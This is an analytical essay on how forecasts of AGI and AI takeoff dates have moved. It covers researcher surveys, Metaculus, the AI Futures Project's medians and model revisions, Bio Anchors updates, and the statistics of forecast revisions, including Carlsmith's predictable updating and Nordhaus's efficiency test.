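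Forecasters also test for acceleration more than once. If they test after every new model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, their risk of at least one false alarm over the whole series is higher than 5%, so the 5% error rate in the calculation doesn't apply to them.

The figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they apply to an observer who sees only when advances arrive. People with access to an AI company can also measure how much of its research AI is doing and whether a shortage of computing power is slowing that research. These measurements could reveal the feedback before it shows up in the trend.

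## How have predicted dates of AI takeoff moved so far?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. If that were literally true, the predicted date would move one year later every year. We can check this by dividing the change in a predicted date by the time between the two forecasts, which gives the drift in years per year. Someone who predicts 2040 in 2025 and 2041 in 2027 has a drift of +0.5. A drift of +1 means the date stays the same number of years away, a drift of 0 means the forecaster keeps the same date, and a negative drift means the date is moving earlier.

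A change in predicted dates is only meaningful if the forecasts are about the same milestone. Few people have repeatedly forecast takeoff itself, so most of the record concerns AGI or the automation of coding.

### The 20-year joke

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away, using a database of 95 dated predictions. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Failed predictions had much the same range of horizons as those whose dates were still in the future.

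Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traced this result to a spreadsheet error. The database didn't record who was an expert, and the analysis had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

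The 15-to-25-year cluster does not depend on that column, but it is weaker evidence for the joke than it looks. The predictions came from different people, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200. To see whether a date recedes, we need the same person or group to answer the same question more than once.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed this to 2040, so his date moved 30 years later in 11 years. He had estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and when computers would match it. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar methods around 2000, and both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Kurzweil was still predicting 2029 in his 2024 book. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers all three men's predictions good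 compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said, though Moravec's first date was clearly wrong.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers several times since 2016. Among other questions, they were asked when AI will be able to outperform humans at every task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The combined median was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, according to the survey paper as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI Impacts Survey*. In the 2023 round, it was 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The forecast horizon fell from 45 years to 38 over six years, then to 24 in one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two rounds.

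Some of that 13-year jump could come from changes in who responded. The combined date also depends on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Using the same method each time should at least make the change between rounds more reliable than either date.

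The researchers' forecasts of easier tasks moved the same way, but not far enough. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI may already have been able to do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The 2023 survey also asked about the job of an AI researcher, which is much more relevant to takeoff. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do that job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043.

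Skilled forecasters without much AI expertise tend to give late dates too. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting political events) gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, a considerably earlier forecast than the one they made in 2022.

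The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. The panel's forecast, which *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares with others, was for AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Experts in a 2023 survey gave 2047, but the difference doesn't show that experts now expect AI later, because the two surveys asked different people about different milestones.

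### Metaculus

Metaculus asks its users when the first general AI system will arrive, defining such a system by four conditions that include some skill with robots. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* reported a median of 2031 at the end of 2024. The median was later, at 2033, in February 2026, but had moved back to late 2030 by mid-2026.

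While the predicted date was getting earlier, someone on an online forum fitted a straight line to the Metaculus medians and found them moving 5.5 years earlier every year. Extending the line to the point where the predicted date equalled the date of the forecast put AGI in October 2025. Another fit, using only forecasts made from 2022 onwards, had the date moving 16 years earlier every year and put AGI on 31 October 2023. So extrapolating a forecaster's revisions is at least as sensitive to the fitting window as extrapolating AI capabilities.

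Metaculus's question about "weak" AGI behaved quite differently. Its median stayed in autumn 2027 from late 2024 to mid-2026.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which it now defines as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 row is based on the group's later statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

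| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
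| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early figures are rough. Kokotajlo's first two medians are guesses based on the 30% and 40% chances he gave for human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

The two forecasters' medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, mostly because Lifland moved his earlier. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased towards them. Then AI did much better than he expected on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median from 2060 to 2050. Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 in December 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there for two years.

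Both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, and other forecasters did much the same. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts, mostly by individual researchers, each with at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These forecasters read the same news and often each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

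The Automated Coder (AC) series is shorter but has a more precise definition.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none published |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

(The December figures are those that AI Futures Project used for comparison in April. In December itself Kokotajlo had written 2030 and Lifland mid-2032.)

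In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead and their coauthors switched to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as their main milestone. They all expected it to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's August median for AC, an earlier milestone, had been January 2030, so his dates must have moved earlier by at least two years in under three months.

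### Which dates receded?

The table shows the drift of each series over the main periods of its history. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Forecast | Period | Change in predicted date | Drift (years per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, AGI | 1988 to 1999 | 2010 to 2040 | +2.7 |
| Kurzweil, AGI | about 2000 to 2024 | none (2029) | 0 |
| AI researchers, all tasks | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −0.2 |
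| AI researchers, all tasks | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | −13 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 to end of 2024 | about 2070 to 2031 | about −9 |
| Metaculus, general AI | end of 2024 to February 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | +1.7 |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | November 2024 to mid-2026 | October to September 2027 | about 0 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2018 to December 2022 | 2070 to 2027 | about −10 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | December 2022 to January 2025 | none (2027) | 0 |
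| Kokotajlo, AGI | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 to December 2030 | +3.5 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2021 to April 2025 | 2060 to 2031 | about −8 |
| Lifland, AGI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 to January 2035 | about +5 |
| Kokotajlo, AC | December 2025 to August 2026 | late 2029 to November 2027 | about −3 |
| Lifland, AC | December 2025 to August 2026 | early 2032 to January 2030 | about −3 |

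None of these series stayed near the +1 implied by the joke. When predicted dates moved later, they moved much faster than that, and in the recent cases they did so for only about a year. Since 2020 the bigger movement has been towards earlier dates, both in the researcher surveys and among people who follow AI closely.

How far a forecaster's predicted date appears to have moved also depends on which two forecasts are compared. Kokotajlo predicted 2030 in November 2020 and December 2030 in January 2026. Those predicted dates are less than a year apart, but for more than two years in between he predicted 2027.

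### Why the dates moved later in 2025

When predicted dates move later, disappointing AI progress is probably not the reason. Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

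Kokotajlo and Lifland's grading of *AI 2027* showed that they had also expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. But Lifland attributes most of his revisions to modelling. He moved his predicted date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 after correcting errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model, and because of "downlift", a finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo first moved his date, from 2027 to 2028, for a similar reason. He was convinced by a forecasting argument that Lifland had helped to develop, though he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had made him receptive to it.

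The December 2025 model can be compared directly with the old one when both forecast the superhuman coder. With every parameter at its median and superexponential growth in METR time horizons, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years later |
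| New parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in METR time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Experiments now require computing power | about 1 year later |

The largest change corrected the old model's implicit assumption that software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated AI's contribution to research on the way to the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from a bug in how the model filled in the values between present-day AI and that milestone, and the rest came from a more optimistic choice of formula.

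Only the new parameter estimates clearly reflect new measurements. About 0.6 years of their effect came from 80% METR time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Most of the move from 2027 to the 2030s came from fixing the calculation, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

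The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved two and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half. Both were already later than the old model's dates, and Lifland says he had added time for errors nobody had found yet.

### Why they moved earlier in 2026

The April revision came mostly from data. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend and the latest models stayed on it, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. They also considered that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

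The revision also involved some judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% METR time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, although no METR measurement showed that one year was enough. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which would bring the date forward by about six months if every doubling took four months. The effect in his model was probably smaller because its doublings get shorter.

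By August the group had two further ways to date the AC. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer it because they are much less uncertain about the uplift an AC would provide than about its METR time horizon. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift from an AC and D is the doubling time, then

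predicted date = today + D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 from an AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift above 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With the other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a predicted date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

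All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters' medians moved only slightly, and the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but Kokotajlo already knew roughly when he expected the AC when he chose the parameters for each method, so the methods were probably not fully independent.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

The main cause of the November revision was METR's report on Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company between August and October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled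 in speed, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a 1.7-fold speed-up means that AI must be helping individual researchers by far more than that. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better software. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra's range is two to three times.

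Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase, and Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold. She concluded that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

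Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations to date the SAR. If research taste kept improving at its recent rate, without further acceleration, the SAR would arrive in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and these gave even earlier dates.

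It is reasonable for forecasters to move their dates this much after one report if the report is right, because it measures the feedback that takeoff depends on. But METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The report also covers only one company, whose progress may have been unusually fast for other reasons. Because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, outside forecasters have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

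In August the group thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*. In November it thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both estimates could be true, because the August figure covers many kinds of progress while the November one covers only the speed-up from AI.

### Davidson's model with newer inputs

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its model and got a later date. People have also rerun Tom Davidson's model with new inputs but the same equations, and got a much earlier date.

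Davidson built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra's median was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Davidson's version added AI's help with research and gave a date in the early 2040s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for computing power and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a recalculation by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI and got 2030.

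The main error was in one input, the growth of effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%, a threefold improvement.

Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in effective compute between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes 21.6 years, which puts AGI in about 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes 11.7 years, which puts AGI in about 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives growth of about 8.3-fold and a date of about 2033, so that input accounts for most of the difference. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research, but its dates are close to those from the full model.

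Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought it would be harder to improve than a system for one narrow task. This adjustment went in the wrong direction, since later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

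She published a wide range of dates, but she gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median. One reason is that the model treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number, as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out. The range therefore left out uncertainty about the input that turned out to matter most.

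## How much should a sound forecast move as time passes?

A forecaster who knows that they will predict 2032 next year should predict 2032 now. More generally, forecasters should expect their revisions to average zero, but they can still sometimes guess the direction of the next one. The rule also doesn't apply to median dates, which are what most AI forecasters publish. So a forecaster whose date moves the same way for years, as Lifland's did from 2021 to April 2025, isn't necessarily making a mistake.

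Take someone's probability that takeoff will start by the end of 2030. If they use their evidence properly, then

average of next year's probability = this year's probability

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold in a year, weighted by how likely they now think each one is. Suppose they give takeoff a 10% chance of starting in each year until it does, and the deadline is four years away. The probability that takeoff starts by the deadline is then 34.4%. After a year without takeoff it falls to 27.1%, and if takeoff starts it rises to 100%. Weighting these two outcomes by 90% and 10% gives 34.4% again. The forecaster is 90% sure that the next revision will be downwards, but shouldn't lower the forecast now, because the small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall.

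The mean date follows the same rule. With a 10% chance each year, the mean wait is ten years. A year without takeoff moves the mean date to 11 years from the original starting point, while takeoff in the first year fixes it at one, and 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 is 10. (Some forecasts have no finite mean, such as those that allow for very weak feedback, and then the rule applies only to probabilities.)

The median behaves differently. It starts 6.6 years away. After a year, it will be 7.6 years from the starting point if takeoff hasn't happened, or one year from it if takeoff has. The average weighted by the probability of each outcome is 6.9 years, so this forecaster should expect to move the median about four months later in the first year. The mode is even less stable, because with a constant yearly chance the most likely year is always the coming one.

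### How fast the median recedes when nothing happens

How quickly the median date moves later as years pass without takeoff depends on the forecaster's assumptions. If the chance of takeoff is a constant 10% a year, the median is always 6.6 years away. People have long joked that AI is always 20 years away, and a perfect forecaster would keep giving that answer if the chance were a constant 3.4% a year.

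Laplace's rule of succession is for people who don't know the yearly chance and have to learn it from the wait. After n years without the event, it gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2). The chance of getting through another m years without the event is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

which equals one half when m is n + 1. The median is therefore about as far ahead as the wait so far, and it moves two years later every year. Someone who started counting in 1956, when AI became a field of research, would have a median of 2097 in 2026 and 2099 in 2027.

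A forecast with a normal distribution recedes more slowly. The table compares all three, using a normal distribution with a mean of 2027 and a standard deviation of three years.

| Event has not happened by | Constant 10% a year | Laplace's rule, counting from 2019 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2030.6 | 2030 | 2027.6 |
| 2027 | 2033.6 | 2036 | 2029.0 |
| 2030 | 2036.6 | 2042 | 2031.2 |
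| 2033 | 2039.6 | 2048 | 2033.8 |

In the last column, the predicted date keeps getting later, but the remaining wait shrinks from 3.6 years to 0.8. None of these forecasters has made an error, and the only belief any of them has changed is whether the event has already happened.

For any smooth distribution, the rate at which waiting alone moves the median is

drift = f(now) / (2 × f(median))

where f is the probability per year that the forecaster originally gave to each date. If they thought the event as likely this year as in the median year, an uneventful year moves the median about six months later.

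Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later at a rate of 3.5 years per year. Lifland's moved later at about five years per year between April 2025 and January 2026. For waiting alone to cause these shifts, Kokotajlo would have had to think AGI was seven times as likely in 2025 as in his median year, and Lifland ten times. But both had thought 2027 was the most likely year, so the passage of time can explain only a little of the shifts, and changes to their models and new evidence have to explain the rest. Waiting can never make the median earlier, so any move to an earlier date must have another cause.

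### Carlsmith on predictable updates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that people who had not worried about AI became worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected better models. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he asked when this is irrational. He wrote about the probability of an AI catastrophe rather than its date, but the same arithmetic applies to the probability of takeoff by a fixed year.

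In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so today they should say 42%. When GPT-6 arrives, their estimate will probably rise by eight points, but there is a one in five chance that it will fall by 32.

A forecaster should see at most a 1/x chance that their probability for an event will ever reach x times its current value. Otherwise, their expected future probability would be higher than their current one. In 2023, for instance, the median AI researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. That person should have seen at most a 10% chance that they would ever raise their estimate to 50%.

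Carlsmith had broken this kind of limit himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that someone would build the advanced AI systems that would cause it at 65%. These numbers imply a risk of only about 8% if the systems are built. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

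Carlsmith's explanation is that distant events feel abstract. Young men may go to war knowing that trenches are unpleasant and still be shocked by them. On this view, a long horizon can bias a forecast even when forecasters have the right facts, and as the horizon shrinks they update on things they had already predicted. Carlsmith mostly offers his own experience as evidence, so it's hard to say how common this bias is.

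But some people should expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of dying is 8%. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile before where the waterfall would be. The passengers will probably see no sign, which will raise their risk to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably harmless should expect to get somewhat more worried as it approaches.

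A sound forecast is also unlikely to swing back and forth many times. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a forecaster at 20% should give less than a half-percent chance to rising to 30% and falling back ten times in a row, because each rise can be at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths. But Carlsmith warns against keeping an old number to look consistent, since that number may have been wrong.

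### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus turned the rule into a test that outsiders can apply to anyone who forecasts the same event repeatedly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that a forecaster's past revisions are information the forecaster already has, so they should not help anyone predict the next one. The usual version of the test fits the equation

revision = a + λ × earlier revision + error

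and checks whether λ is zero. Suppose λ is 0.3 for revisions made every quarter. A forecaster who has just moved a date one year earlier will on average move it another 0.3 years next quarter, 0.09 the quarter after, and so on, for a further 0.43 years in total. They should have moved it by 1.43 years in the first place.

Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, which means the forecasters were responding to news too slowly.

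Later work suggests that this is often a problem with averages. A World Economic Forum article (2014) reports that average GDP forecasts were still sluggish even though individuals revised quite often. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to their own news while the consensus under-reacts. This can happen if forecasters see different news, so that one revises too far while the others have not yet revised.

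Something similar may happen with AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two surveys of the same people nine months apart. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Two surveys are too few to show whether the average is lagging.

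Nobody appears to have published results of Nordhaus's test for predicted dates of AGI or takeoff. The closest work is *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, which analyzed about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all subjects. On most of them, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next, probably because a few new forecasts could move the median. The questions with the most forecasts had a day-to-day correlation of perhaps 0.1, so yesterday's change explained about 1% of the variation in today's. Over two days, the effect vanished. This is a good result for Metaculus, but a test over one or two days can't detect whether people take a year to accept a new trend.

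The AI Futures Project's history of its AGI forecasts allows a crude check for sluggishness over longer periods. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved eight times, not counting changes too small to show up in the rounded dates. For each forecaster, five of the seven moves after the first went in the same direction as the previous move. This is only weak evidence of sluggishness, because at least five would match 23% of the time if each move were equally likely to go either way, and the two men influence each other.

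Even a long run of revisions in one direction would be hard to interpret, because takeoff has not happened yet. A reader of the Metaculus analysis gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of getting at least one zero starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and 0% after the tenth. Each downward revision is correct, and the revisions look predictable only because we have left out the cases where a zero came up.

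The usual remedy is to pool forecasts of many events. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed how this makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when there are few forecasts of each event. Takeoff will happen at most once, but AI forecasters also make plenty of predictions about benchmarks and revenue, and many of those can now be checked against outcomes.

### How short-range forecasts turned out

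Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents, most of them fairly new to the field. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most researchers did.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
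|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
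| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were nearly exact, although both scores rose a great deal during the year. The respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and their largest underestimates were of Cybench scores and revenue. Some people had thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

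The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was out of date. The survey's $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and close 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than the median forecast implied.

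Over one year, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a good record over that period is little help in deciding whose takeoff date to trust.

Todd scored a wider range of people in October 2026 and found that they had done worse. Most forecasters on a panel he joined in August 2025 expected less progress on FrontierMath than he did. He predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

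The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was best to assume six to 18 months. He also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on GDP or employment so far.

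### One surprise counted many times

It is tempting to treat each underestimate as a separate piece of evidence that forecasters are too cautious, but the questions overlap. A model that gets better at reasoning will usually improve at mathematics, programming and computer security together. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information about forecasters' average bias as

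n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth about two.

Even the summary of a single set of predictions depends on how people combine the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 ran at 58% to 66% of the pace in *AI 2027* when they combined the results by category. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, which was the opposite of Todd's error.

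Todd attributes his misses mainly to the faster trend continuing when his forecasts had only half allowed for it. He had also misread benchmark scores. When scores are low, steady progress tends to double them in equal periods, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better.

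Someone who reasons perfectly can still make a run of errors like this. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed to work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest rates, which markets seem to mispredict in the same direction for years. If a trend shifts slowly and people have to learn about the shift from noisy data, their revisions will look predictable afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted them at the time.

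To show that forecasters are sluggish, we would need to see them repeat the same error after learning of it. There is some evidence of this. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they overestimated growth in computing power. In the summer of 2022, 169 people took part in another tournament. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

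The clearest case is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The longest 80% METR time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original long-run figure, but METR had published much shorter doubling times in January. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

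The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so they seem to have expected each doubling to take nearly three years after 2026. They may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but the surprise of 2025 doesn't excuse this forecast, because the faster trend had been public for months when they made it.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

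Todd and the panel both had to guess how long a fast trend would continue. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes that people who have no idea what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 he would expect about seven more years. This is Laplace's rule again, applied to the end of a trend instead of the arrival of an event.

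If a trend has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts at least m more is

n / (n + m)

With n at seven, the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. The seven years is the median, although Alexander calls it an average; the mean of this distribution is infinite. As long as the trend continues, its median end date moves two years later every year.

Alexander is replying to people who correctly say that every exponential eventually levels off. Forecasters often expect this to happen far too soon. He shows that the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would soon flatten, and that solar forecasters predicted every year that installations would stop accelerating. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR time horizons and predicted that growth would slow, but the next model's time horizon was well above their curve. These cases were chosen because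 the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a predicted slowdown arrives on time.

The default's estimate also depends on when the trend began. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the METR time horizon would take about 22 months to grow from 27 to 2,000 hours. Under the default, the chance that the trend lasts that long is 79% if it began in 2019 and 61% if it began with the faster growth of early 2024.

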